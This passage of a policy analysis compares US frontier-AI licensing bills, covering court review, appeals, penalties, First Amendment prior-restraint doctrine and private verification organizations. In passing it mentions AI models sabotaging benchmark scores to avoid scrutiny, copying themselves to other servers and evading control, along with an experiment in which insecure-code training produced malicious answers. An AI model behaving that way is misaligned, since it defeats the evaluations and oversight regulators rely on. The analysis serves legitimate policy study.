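S. 5616 has no provision on court review of a refusal. It lets the Attorney General sue to enforce the act (§9(b)) but gives developers no similar right to sue. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 would probably fill the gap, because it lets people harmed by a final agency action challenge it in federal court unless Congress has ruled that out, and courts presume that Congress hasn't. The statute on foreign-investment review, which S. 5616 resembles, bars courts from reviewing the president's decision to block a deal. S. 5616 has no such bar, which leaves a refused developer better placed than a foreign buyer. Even under the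 foreign-investment statute, an appeals court held in Ralls v. CFIUS (2014) that a company subject to such a decision was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

Under Bennett v. Spear (1997), an agency action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A prohibition appears to do both, even though the developer could still appeal inside the department. In Darby v. Cisneros (1993), the Supreme Court held that people suing under the Administrative Procedure Act don't have to use an optional internal appeal first. An agency can make the appeal compulsory by regulation, but only if it suspends its decision during the appeal.

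Since S. 5616 makes the appeal optional, a developer could apparently sue on day 95. To require an appeal first, the Commerce Department would have to lift the prohibition for up to 90 days, long enough for a developer to publish the weights. Congress could avoid this by putting the appeal requirement in the statute. *Governing AI R&D* urges lawmakers to address such litigation risks before a law takes effect.

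A developer probably still could not sue while its re-review was pending, because appeals courts generally hold that a decision stops being final for a party that has asked the agency to reconsider it.

The judge would review the office's decision rather than decide whether the model was safe. The usual standard is whether the refusal was arbitrary or capricious, which in practice means whether the office considered the relevant evidence and explained itself rationally. The judge would normally look only at the material the office had when it decided. In Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A developer that merely disagreed with the office about the likelihood of misuse would probably lose. It would have a much better chance if the office had ignored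 its own rubrics or misread a test result.

Judges defer less to agencies on questions of law. Since Chevron v. NRDC (1984), they had deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes, but Loper Bright ended that practice. A judge would therefore decide independently whether "insufficiently mitigated" risks must exceed the baseline, or whether "cyber risks" include attacks that a model starts on its own. The judge would still defer to the office on whether a particular safeguard worked. The line between these questions is not always clear, because Loper Bright also recognized that Congress can give an agency discretion by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The government would argue that "insufficiently" is another such word.

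If a developer won its case, the court would normally cancel the refusal and send the matter back to the agency rather than grant clearance itself. Under S. 5616, the developer could then launch before the office issued a new refusal, unless the judge kept the old refusal in force while the office corrected its reasoning. Under the model bill, the developer would still have no permit.

An ordinary lawsuit could easily take a year. The developer could ask the judge to suspend the prohibition immediately, but it would have to show that it was likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The judge would also weigh the public interest, and few judges would want to set aside a finding about bioweapons that early in the case. The First Amendment may require faster court review if releasing a model counts as speech.

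### Appeals under the 2024 model bill

According to Mowshowitz, the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill lets a developer that loses before its initial panel appeal to a standing board, which may decide the issues afresh, and then to the courts (§11). The panel consists of three randomly chosen human officials, whom the bill calls "AI Judges".

A standing board could reduce the luck of random panel assignment by reversing the most unusual decisions. But Mowshowitz saw no easy way to handle resubmissions. If each new application goes to a new panel, a developer can keep applying until it draws a lenient one. Sending repeat applications to the original panel would prevent this, although officials may be reluctant to admit they were wrong.

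The model bill apparently gives a second agency official legal standing to challenge an agency head who isn't cautious enough. Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, praised this provision. The official is probably the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, though Robins thought confidentiality rules could stop the deputy from acting. Neither Robins nor Mowshowitz describes a right for advocacy groups, competitors or the public to appeal against a permit.

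The bill would also limit how courts could help a refused applicant. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, the forum version of Mowshowitz's review, quotes a clause protecting rules that make a definition or scoring criterion stricter. A court could weaken or set aside such a rule only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would not pose major security risks, or that the rule exceeded the agency's authority (§6(i)). An applicant could still argue that a panel had misapplied the scoring criteria, but would struggle to show that the criteria were unreasonable.

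Mowshowitz's first instinct was that a judge would laugh at this clause, though he found the two exceptions reasonable. A commenter on the forum version was more critical, calling section 6 "a sort of one-way ratchet" because the agency would have to make findings before relaxing its rules but not before tightening them.

The agency could also tighten the rules while an appeal was pending. If it found that delay would leave a major security risk in place, it could skip the 60-day wait that normally lets Congress examine a major new rule (§6(f)(1)). An applicant might then lose under one scoring rule and appeal under a stricter one. The newer rule would protect the public better, but the older one would be fairer to a developer that had already trained its model.

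### Which mistake to guard against

Mowshowitz objects that these appeals protect against the wrong error. Criminal courts give defendants extra protection because the priority is to avoid punishing the innocent. With frontier models, he argues, the priority should be to never wrongly approve training or release, yet companies get "multiple bites at the apple". He would rather give them an easier test and fewer attempts.

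Letting only applicants appeal reduces wrongful refusals but increases wrongful approvals. Suppose, for illustration, that the panel and the appeals board each wrongly approve 10 percent of dangerous models and wrongly refuse 20 percent of safe ones, that their mistakes are independent, and that every refused applicant appeals. The two reviews together approve 19 percent of dangerous models, because the board approves a tenth of the 90 percent that the panel refused. Only 4 percent of safe models fail both reviews. If an official also appeals every approval, the board decides every case, so 10 percent of dangerous models are approved and 20 percent of safe ones are refused.

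Now suppose that 5 in every 100 applications involve a dangerous model. For about every 220 applications, letting both sides appeal would stop one more dangerous model but also block about 34 more safe ones. That could be worthwhile if a dangerous model might kill thousands of people, but not if it would mostly help petty criminals. In practice, the board would read the same test results as the panel and might make the same mistakes, so a second hearing would reverse fewer approvals and fewer refusals than in this example.

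The due-process objection is that the judgment of three officials shouldn't be enough for the government to block a product worth billions. Under Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), courts decide how much procedure the Constitution requires by weighing the private interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of more safeguards and the government's interest. Because developers have a lot at stake and the tests are unreliable, developers have a good claim to see the evidence and respond to it. They have a weaker claim to an entirely new decision each time they lose.

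Appeals also put pressure on officials to justify their decisions. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that any vetting regime for AI would probably punish politically disfavored companies. It also complains that under the White House's existing evaluation process, no one knows what made some models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. With a written explanation, a developer could learn what to fix. But this would do less to protect disfavored companies, because a hostile official can usually write a plausible explanation.

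Outsiders who think an approval was a mistake have much weaker protection. In FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to the FDA's rules on an abortion drug because the doctors and groups that brought it hadn't shown an injury that gave them the right to sue. People worried about a future AI catastrophe would have similar trouble showing an injury. Under S. 5616, they would also have to overcome the courts' reluctance to review an official's choice not to act.

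This imbalance makes the model bill's internal challenger, the public-interest deputy, valuable. Congress could limit the board to correcting legal errors and misread evidence, and let the deputy appeal on the same terms as applicants. Developers would still have a remedy against careless refusals, but neither side could demand a new decision just because it had lost a close case.

### Disputing noncompliance under S. 2938

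S. 2938 has no appeal route because it has no procedure for refusing a developer permission to deploy. A developer could disagree with the Department of Energy about whether it had participated or handed over enough material, and the developer's right to deploy depends on the answer (§4(b)). The bill doesn't define participation or appoint anyone to settle such a dispute.

If the department formally found a developer noncompliant, the developer could probably sue at once. In Sackett v. EPA (2012), the Environmental Protection Agency had ordered a couple to restore a building site, and their potential penalties grew every day they refused. The Supreme Court let them challenge the order under the Administrative Procedure Act without waiting for the agency to sue them. A developer found noncompliant under S. 2938 would be in much the same position but would face far larger penalties.

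An informal warning or another request for data would be harder to challenge because it might not count as final. The developer could ask a court to declare that it had complied, or it could hand over the materials under protest and sue afterwards, although winning would not undo the disclosure.

A developer that kept deploying during the dispute and lost would owe at least $365 million after a year. The Supreme Court held in Ex parte Young (1908) that penalties severe enough to deter people from testing a law in court can be unconstitutional, but a chance to sue before the fines accumulated would probably answer that objection. Congress could make such a suit easier by requiring the department to give each developer, within a fixed period, either a certificate of compliance or a written list of what was missing. The developer could then launch with confidence or challenge the list.

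### Fines and prison terms

S. 2938 sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day (§4(c)), while S. 5616 makes the same amount the maximum (§9(d)). A developer that filed a minor document one day late would owe at least $1 million under S. 2938. Under S. 5616, the Under Secretary would also have to fine the developer, but the fine could be as low as one dollar.

The maximum fine under S. 5616, $1 million a day, would affect small companies much more than large ones. A developer with $5 billion in revenue over three years, the threshold for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, takes in about $4.6 million a day, so it might pay the fine and still profit from a prohibited model. A developer with $50 million over the same period, the threshold for the next tier down, takes in about $46,000 a day, and the fine would be nearly 22 times that. A maximum based on revenue would deter large companies better without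 ruining small ones.

The more serious deterrent in S. 5616 is prison, with a term of up to 10 years for anyone who knowingly deploys a prohibited model (§9(c)). Prosecutors would probably have to prove that the defendant knew about the prohibition. The risk may extend beyond executives, because the bill's definition of a developer includes any person who trains or fine-tunes a covered model (§3(4)). A defendant could argue at trial that the prohibition was unlawful, but could face years in prison if that argument failed. S. 2938 has no prison term.

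The 2024 model bill has the harshest sentences. According to Mowshowitz, its felonies carry 10 to 25 years. They include training a model after the agency rejects the permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions and knowingly making false statements in an application (§15(b)). Misdemeanors carry six months to a year, plus fines. They include using a frontier model without a permit, submitting a knowingly incomplete application and sabotaging a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny (§15(c)).

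Mowshowitz thought this division created a bad incentive. A developer that was refused a permit and went ahead anyway would commit a felony, while one that never applied might commit only a misdemeanor. A company that expected a refusal would therefore risk less by not applying. He also wanted to make sabotaging a benchmark a felony, because he saw it as equivalent to lying on an application. Robins likewise thought some punishments were too light for violations that could prove pivotal.

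The model bill would also expose developers to private lawsuits over harm from their models, with strict liability, possible punitive damages and an exception for good-faith errors (§14(a)). A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that it had no way to foresee the model's misalignment. Neither Senate bill creates a private right to sue, so a company that complied with either would face only the liability existing law imposes.

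### Who may impose the fines

S. 5616 has the Under Secretary issue fines and does not provide for a hearing or a jury. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't fine a hedge fund manager for fraud in its own tribunal, because the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury trial. The Court emphasized that the fine was meant to punish him rather than compensate investors, and that the charge closely resembled fraud claims that courts had long handled.

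Fines under S. 5616 would also be punitive, but many of the violations would have no close equivalent in older law. In Atlas Roofing (1977), the Court let an agency fine employers without a jury for breaking new workplace safety rules, and Jarkesy distinguished that decision without overruling it. The Under Secretary might therefore be able to fine a developer that failed to run the required evaluation. A fine for falsifying the results would be much more vulnerable to challenge, because the charge would closely resemble fraud.

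It would be safer for the Attorney General to seek fines in federal court, where the developer could demand a jury. S. 5616 already lets the Attorney General ask a court for "appropriate relief" (§9(b)), but a judge might doubt that this includes fines that another clause assigns to the Under Secretary. S. 2938 doesn't specify who imposes its fines. If the Secretary of Energy imposed them, the Jarkesy objection could also apply.

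Jarkesy probably wouldn't affect the power to refuse a model, because a prohibition is meant to prevent harm rather than punish anyone. The government could keep a model off the market while a jury decided whether its developer owed a fine.

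## The free-speech objection to approval before release

A developer denied approval would have a much stronger court case if releasing a model counted as speech. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute took this view of the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill, calling it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint" in a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted. A prior restraint is a government bar on expression before it takes place, and courts presume that it is invalid. Mowshowitz did not respond to the legal argument. He thought critics at Cato and Reason said such things about almost every bill, and he wished someone would predict which ones courts would strike down.

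Duffield is right only if releasing a model is a form of expression, which is unsettled, and the bill's procedure lacks the safeguards courts require when officials license expression. The second condition is easier to show, since S. 5616, S. 2938 and the model bill all have serious defects in their safeguards, though drafters could fix most of them in a few sentences.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

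The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government controlled the export of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a license to post the source code of his encryption program, Snuffle, online. In 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas. The rules gave officials 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants couldn't challenge a refusal in court. The panel's decision isn't binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed its rules.

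In Junger v. Daley (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The Second Circuit took a similar approach in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), upholding an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. These cases may matter again because of recent export controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the Commerce Department used them in 2026 to restrict access to two Anthropic models.

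The most detailed application of these cases to AI licensing comes from Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*. Alex Mark did most of the work under the supervision of Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute calls the paper a starting point because the topic is outside its expertise. Mark reaches a different conclusion for each part of a model and its release:

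- The code for training and running a model is probably protected. People write it, read it and discuss it, much as cryptographers discussed Snuffle. Restricting a company's commercial code might raise different concerns from restricting academic work.
- Weights are probably unprotected. Nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one, and they give instructions to a machine rather than ideas to a person.
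- Outputs are probably protected as the speech of the person using the model, but not as the speech of the model itself.
- A license for open release, or for access through an API (the interface through which customers' software uses a hosted model), would be an administrative prior restraint. Courts could accept it if it had adequate procedural safeguards, and might not require those if it were neutral as to content.

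The conclusion about weights matters most for an open release, and it is less secure than it looks. Mark compares weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and reads the Ninth Circuit as denying free-speech protection to object code. But the panel said it had no opinion on object code.

Even if weights express nothing, restricting them could restrict speech. In Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink because it fell on newspapers. The government could cite Arcara v. Cloud Books (1986), in which the Court let New York close a bookstore used for prostitution because the law targeted conduct unrelated to books. A license for frontier models falls between these cases, because its purpose is to prevent attacks but it restricts a tool people use to write almost anything.

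Scholars also disagree about outputs. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* argues that chatbot text easily meets the test the Supreme Court applied to video games in 2011. Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) takes the opposite view. Austin and Levy (2025) would protect something as speech only if the speaker knows what he said when he said it, which would exclude much of what machine-learning systems produce. This test focuses on the speaker, but the First Amendment also protects listeners. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail.

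Some critics of regulation want free-speech protections to cover the model itself. The blog post *The Once and Future Fable 5* attributes this view to lawyer Preston Byrne. It responds that code is technically speech, but so are many other things that the government regulates.

Courts have barely begun to address these arguments. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son talked to one of its characters and then killed himself. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, and the parties later settled, according to TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026). Because of the settlement, no appeals court ruled on whether the chatbot's words were speech.

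Justice Samuel Alito raised a related doubt in a nonbinding concurrence in Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a case about social media moderation. He asked whether an AI algorithm's decisions are as expressive as a human's when even its programmers can't fully explain them. No frontier licensing statute exists, so no court has ruled on one.

### What courts require of a licensing system

The First Amendment allows some licensing. In Times Film v. Chicago (1961), the Supreme Court held that a city could require theaters to submit films to officials before showing them. But in Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Court set conditions that made such systems much harder to run.

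Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore theater without submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted the censors would have approved the film but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the system as a whole endangered speech. By the same reasoning, a developer with a harmless model could challenge an AI licensing law without first applying and being refused.

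Under Freedman, a censorship system needs three safeguards. The censor has to prove that the film is unprotected. Within a short fixed period, the censor must either grant a license or go to court to stop the showing. The court must then decide promptly, because only a judge can impose a valid final restraint.

Maryland's law had none of these. It set no deadline for the censors, and in the only reported case with a known timetable, the exhibitor waited four months for an initial court ruling and six for a final one. The justices also had evidence that the censors made mistakes, since Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case.

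The Court pointed to a New York procedure for obscene books as a model. Under that procedure, a hearing took place one day after the parties had set out their positions, and the judge ruled within two days of the hearing's end. The Court didn't impose that timetable on films, which exhibitors schedule well in advance, and suggested that exhibitors could submit films early enough to settle disputes before opening night. But in Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack (1968), it rejected a Chicago process that took 50 to 57 days before a court became involved.

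Later cases relaxed the rules for licenses that don't require officials to judge a particular work. In FW/PBS v. Dallas (1990), the police chief had 30 days to approve a license for an adult business, but other officials first had to complete inspections that had no deadline. Six justices found this unconstitutional because a time limit that officials can extend indefinitely does little to protect an applicant.

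Those six disagreed about who should have to go to court. Three would have applied every Freedman safeguard, including the requirement that the government sue. The other three thought applicants could bring the case themselves, because the city was only checking their general qualifications and each business had a strong incentive to sue. An AI reviewer would judge a specific product, as a film censor does, but a developer with billions of dollars at stake has at least as much incentive to sue as a Dallas bookstore. A court could therefore require a strict deadline without making the government sue first.

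Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002) relaxed the rules further for content-neutral permits. A group campaigning to legalize marijuana challenged Chicago's permit system for events in parks. Officials had 28 days to decide and could refuse only on 13 listed grounds, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The Supreme Court held that such a system needs adequate standards and effective court review, but not the Freedman safeguards.

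In City of Littleton v. Z. J. Gifts D-4 (2004), another case about adult businesses, the Court said that applicants must get a prompt decision from a judge, not just a prompt chance to sue. But the city didn't have to write special court deadlines into its ordinance. Colorado's ordinary procedures were enough, partly because the city applied fairly objective criteria that didn't depend on the content of particular books or films.

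### Film censor or park official

Whether an AI license has to meet the stricter rules depends largely on whether a court considers it content-neutral. Mark expects approval laws to contain both content-neutral and content-based requirements. A test of whether a model copies itself to another server is about conduct, while a test of whether it will explain how to grow a pathogen is about what its text tells the reader.

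Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to rules based on content, which means the government must show a compelling interest and draft the rule narrowly to serve it. For a content-neutral rule, the government needs only an important interest and a reasonably close fit, and courts have often upheld software restrictions under this test, as the Second Circuit did in Corley. A restriction on software that isn't speech doesn't have to pass either test. In Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli (2000), the Second Circuit held that a program issuing trading signals was not protected speech as sold, because customers were supposed to follow the signals mechanically.

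Mark thinks safety tests differ from censorship in their purpose, and contrasts them with the censorship of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that deflects questions about the Tiananmen Square protests. But training a model to pass a safety test can change what it says on other subjects. Mark cites an experiment in which training models to write insecure code also led them to give malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code. A court might dismiss such changes as side effects, but it would have more reason to worry if the law let officials add requirements as they went along, because an official could then demand a change in a model's political answers and call it a safety fix.

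National security is the government's strongest argument, but it hasn't always been enough. In New York Times v. United States (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In United States v. The Progressive (1979), a trial judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order.

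Mark finds a more useful precedent in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010). The Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as conflict resolution, and didn't require proof that an attack was imminent. On this reasoning, the government could restrict a model that would help terrorists make biological weapons, even if no one had yet used it that way. Mark is less confident about loss of control, which some courts may find too abstract.

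The comparison with Holder is limited because the law in that case covered help given directly to listed groups, and the Court emphasized that people remained free to speak about those groups independently. A developer that publishes weights offers them to everyone. The government would need to explain why the danger from a few users justifies keeping the model from millions of others. It could probably do so for a model shown to be able to help novices make a pathogen.

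S. 5616 is easier to defend on national security grounds than either of the other bills, because it limits refusals of approval to five kinds of danger. But much of the review would examine what a model tells people about subjects such as biology and hacking, so a court could easily find the review content-based.

### The three procedures under these tests

#### S. 5616

S. 5616 does not bar developers from releasing a model during the review. This weakens it as a safety law but helps it against a free-speech challenge, because the review itself does not restrain publication. But if the Commerce Department used its power over timelines to make developers wait 95 days, the wait would be much longer than the 57 days that the Supreme Court rejected for films. A judge might allow more time for a complicated technical review, but no case guarantees it.

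A standstill would also make the missing deadline for accepting a notice a serious problem, since Dallas's 30-day limit failed for a similar reason. The lack of a default rule would make this worse, because a developer could reach day 90 with neither permission to launch nor a refusal to challenge.

A formal prohibition would raise problems even without a standstill. An official would impose it, the developer would have to sue to have it lifted, and anyone who knowingly deployed the model in the meantime would risk prison. In Freedman, the Supreme Court objected to a similar arrangement in which Maryland could convict an exhibitor even though no court had ruled on the film.

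The limited grounds for refusal, the fixed rubrics and the duty to explain a prohibition would all help the government in court. The Under Secretary also bears at least part of the burden of proof, which would help too.

Congress could fix the timing by borrowing CFIUS's limit of ten business days for responding to a notice. It could also make clearance automatic if the office missed its deadline. To satisfy Freedman fully, the bill would have to give the office a short period, perhaps 30 days, to either clear the model or ask a federal court for an injunction, and require the court to rule quickly. Letting developers submit a model before they finish testing it would reduce the delay further, much as the Supreme Court suggested for films.

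Automatic clearance is hardest to accept for open-weight models. But making only those models wait for a decision would put the longest restraint on the releases that most resemble Bernstein's plan to publish his work for others to study. The office could instead ask a judge for a short temporary order whenever it needed more time on an open model. It would then have to show some evidence of danger, not just a backlog.

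#### S. 2938

Like Maryland's film law, S. 2938 forbids release until officials have what they require and sets no deadline for them to act. The Supreme Court treats the lack of a deadline as a form of unlimited discretion, because an official can then block release indefinitely without ever refusing it.

The bill's best defense is that the Department of Energy can't refuse a model because of its test results. A court might therefore see the ban as a neutral rule that makes developers cooperate, and apply the looser legal test from the Chicago parks case. The bill would still have trouble meeting that test, which requires adequate standards and effective court review. The department never has to decide whether a developer has complied, so a judge might have no decision to review.

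Congress could fix this by listing the materials the department may request and giving it 30 days from receipt to certify compliance or object. If the department did neither, the law would treat the developer as compliant. This would weaken the program only slightly, because the department could keep testing a model after its release.

#### The 2024 model bill

The model bill is the most vulnerable of the three to this objection, even though it has a 60-day deadline and a right of appeal to the courts (§11). Sixty days is slightly longer than the Chicago process that the Supreme Court rejected, and a developer would need four permits. If the panel missed its deadline, the AI model would apparently stay off the market.

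The court appeal helps answer the objection, but it comes only after the agency's own appeals board has ruled, and the bill's special protection for stricter scoring rules would limit what a judge could do. The applicant also has to persuade the panel, whereas Freedman puts the burden of proof on the censor.

The reputation factor is probably the worst defect. In City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer (1988), the Supreme Court struck down parts of an ordinance that let a mayor decide, with almost no standards, who could put newspaper racks on public property. The justices worried that officials could use such power to punish critics. An AI panel that can refuse a permit because of an applicant's reputation could likewise punish a company whose executives had criticized the president.

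Requiring a new deployment permit after any substantial change in the user base raises a further free-speech problem. Regulators often limit who can buy dangerous goods, but a publisher normally does not need government approval to reach new readers. The hardware permit is much less vulnerable to the objection, because owning a collection of chips is not expression and the permit depends mainly on security and customer checks.

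Drafters could fix much of this without abandoning permits. They could replace reputation with a list of proven violations, set minimum scores in advance, require automatic approval of overdue applications and remove the special protection for stricter rules. They could also let a developer expand its user base without a new permit unless the new users created a specific risk.

Shifting the burden of proof would be a much bigger change, because the bill is mainly meant to make developers show that their models are safe. If a court treated the permits as censorship, the agency would have to prove danger with the same uncertain tests that developers now struggle to use to prove safety. Anthropic's draft comes closer to what Freedman requires, since the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before halting a model, but developers wouldn't need approval to launch.

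## Bills that rely on private assessors and emergency orders

The free-speech objection is strongest when an official judges each model before anyone outside the company can use it. Some proposals reduce that official's role. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 model bill and the FRONTIER Act assign much of the testing to private assessors. The FRONTIER Act and a second House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), let a cabinet secretary shut a model down in an emergency. Both methods would interfere less with harmless models than a 90-day review, but they work only if somebody notices a danger in time and has the power to act.

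### Permits based on private audits

Under the Responsible AI Act, as the Center for AI Policy (2025) describes it, independent auditors would evaluate a frontier system and certify that it has enough safeguards to prevent a catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. The bill exempts narrow systems and developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. The Center's announcement gives no deadline for the audit or the permit decision and doesn't mention an appeal process.

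This proposal would still require developers to get approval. Its main advantage over the Center's 2024 bill is that officials would check an audit instead of judging everything themselves, so the office could be smaller. Auditors could also start work while the developer was still testing the model.

Any such scheme is weakest when a developer disputes an auditor's decision. Developers can normally challenge a federal office's refusal in court, but a private auditor that withholds a certificate isn't a federal agency. The developer's obvious remedy would be to try another auditor, but if it could keep switching until one agreed, the certificate would be weak evidence of compliance. One fix is to require every auditor, including any the developer dropped, to send its findings to the office.

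### How the FRONTIER Act licenses assessors

Under the FRONTIER Act, an organization that wants to become an independent verification organization (IVO) must send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan (§3(c)(2)(A)). The plan must describe the organization's tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe fixes and check them, its staff's qualifications, and any subcontractors. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses meet the act's standard.

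The word "ensure" sets a demanding standard, because current tests rarely settle whether a model is safe. An Under Secretary who read it strictly might not license anyone, so they would have to read it loosely to get the system started.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if its plan proves misleading, it seriously departs from that plan, it loses its independence or its methods become obsolete. An IVO also loses its license if models it verified fall short of the standard, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. This rule gives IVOs a good reason to report problems, but it may also push them to report every conceivable weakness, because a longer list of recommendations better protects their licenses.

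Only very large developers have to retain an IVO. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules but sets no deadline for granting the first license. A developer's one-year period to retain an IVO starts only when the Under Secretary licenses the first one with capacity to take a client, and the first report could come six months after that. If everyone used all the time allowed, the first report would arrive about two years after enactment, plus however long the first license took.

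#### What they assess, and how often

An IVO assesses the developer as a company. It examines the developer's frontier AI framework (its written plan for managing catastrophic risks), its governance, and how it monitors and responds to risks (§5(b)). The assessment includes models that the developer uses only internally. The IVO is entitled to access unredacted records, staff and systems, though the developer may impose reasonable security rules. The IVO's report must describe any serious limits on access.

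The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least once every six months. It does not have to examine a particular model before release. At the 2026 median of one release every 49 days, a leading developer could launch three or four models between six-month reports. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a major change to a model. If an IVO concludes that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it must send a supplemental report within seven days (§5(i)).

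When a regular assessment finds a deficiency, the FRONTIER Act sets out these steps (§5(f), (g), (j)):

1. The IVO sends its report and recommended fixes to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

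If the opinion is that the developer's plan is inadequate, the Under Secretary could order another assessment, and bad publicity might push the developer to improve the plan. But the bill's list of punishable violations (§5(p)(2)) covers failures to hire an IVO, give it access or file documents, and doesn't include failure to fix the problem. The Under Secretary must also write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license" (§3(c)(4)), but these are part of the rules for overseeing IVOs, so they are a weak basis for giving orders to developers.

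Less obviously, the government could also enforce a developer's own promises. Large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish, and the Attorney General can seek an injunction or fines of up to $1 million a day if they don't (§4(a), (j)). A company that had promised not to release a model above some danger level could therefore face a court order if it released one anyway. But it could change the promise first, because it has until 30 days after the change to publish a justification. Federal minimum requirements would make weakening a promise harder. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes such minimums as binding on frameworks, and the Under Secretary would write them under §3(b). But §4(a), the clause that the fines enforce, doesn't mention them.

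Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the private-verifier model, supports the bill but objects to this omission. It wants the government to be able to push companies to close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. This seems right because a power to order a specific fix, with a right to contest it in court, would be far less drastic than suspending the model, and officials would be more likely to use it.

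### Weighing benefits against risk

IVOs apply a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its precautions are good enough that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both (§2(1)). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain harmful conduct by the model without human oversight, or the model evading control (§2(6)).

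A test of risk alone can give the opposite result from the FRONTIER Act's test. Suppose an assessor estimates that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills a million people, and that it will save 300 lives by speeding up drug research. The expected loss is 100 lives, fewer than the 300 saved, so the model passes the FRONTIER Act's test. It would fail a rule that capped the chance of such an attack at 1 in a million, because its risk is 100 times higher. A model with a 1 in a million chance would meet the cap, but could fail the FRONTIER Act's test if it did almost nothing useful.

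The case for counting benefits is that delay also harms people, as supporters of faster reactor licensing argue. A reviewer who considers only risk has no reason to approve a model that is slightly dangerous but extremely valuable. But an assessor would have to predict the benefits before anyone used the model, and would probably rely heavily on the developer's own forecasts. The estimate of 300 lives could easily be 30 or 3,000, and at 30 the model fails. The benefits may also go to different people from those who bear the risk.

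A more technical flaw is that the definition compares total benefits with total risk. In the example, a cheap filter might remove nine tenths of the danger without making the model less useful. But the model already passes without the filter, so the IVO's report, which only has to recommend fixes "necessary to achieve" the standard, doesn't have to recommend it. Congress could add a duty to take precautions that cost little compared with the harm they prevent.

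The FRONTIER Act sets a better baseline than S. 5616, but it is still unclear. Information doesn't count as a catastrophic risk if the public can get it in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore couldn't excuse a dangerous answer because a rival's chatbot gives the same one. However, the clause on weapons covers only assistance "that is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from a popular chatbot is publicly available.

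### Whether private assessors can do the job

The developer picks its IVO and would presumably pay it. Few developers are large enough to need one, so an IVO might have only two or three possible clients, and losing one could ruin it. The FRONTIER Act bans financial ties and result-based payments for the separate annual audits that large developers must undergo (§4(c)). It has no such ban for IVOs, whose work matters more, and leaves their conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary.

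A licensed IVO would also be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, unless a victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury (§5(q)). Perhaps no insurer would cover the work without some protection, but immunity this broad leaves the threat of losing its license as almost the only external pressure on a careless assessor.

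Fathom argues that this threat is enough to make the market work. IVOs would compete to improve their methods, and the government would revoke the licenses of those whose work didn't hold up. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient assessor might please its clients for ten years before anything exposed it. By then, a stricter competitor might have gone out of business. Ad hoc assessments could expose poor work much sooner if the Under Secretary regularly sent a second IVO to repeat the first one's tests.

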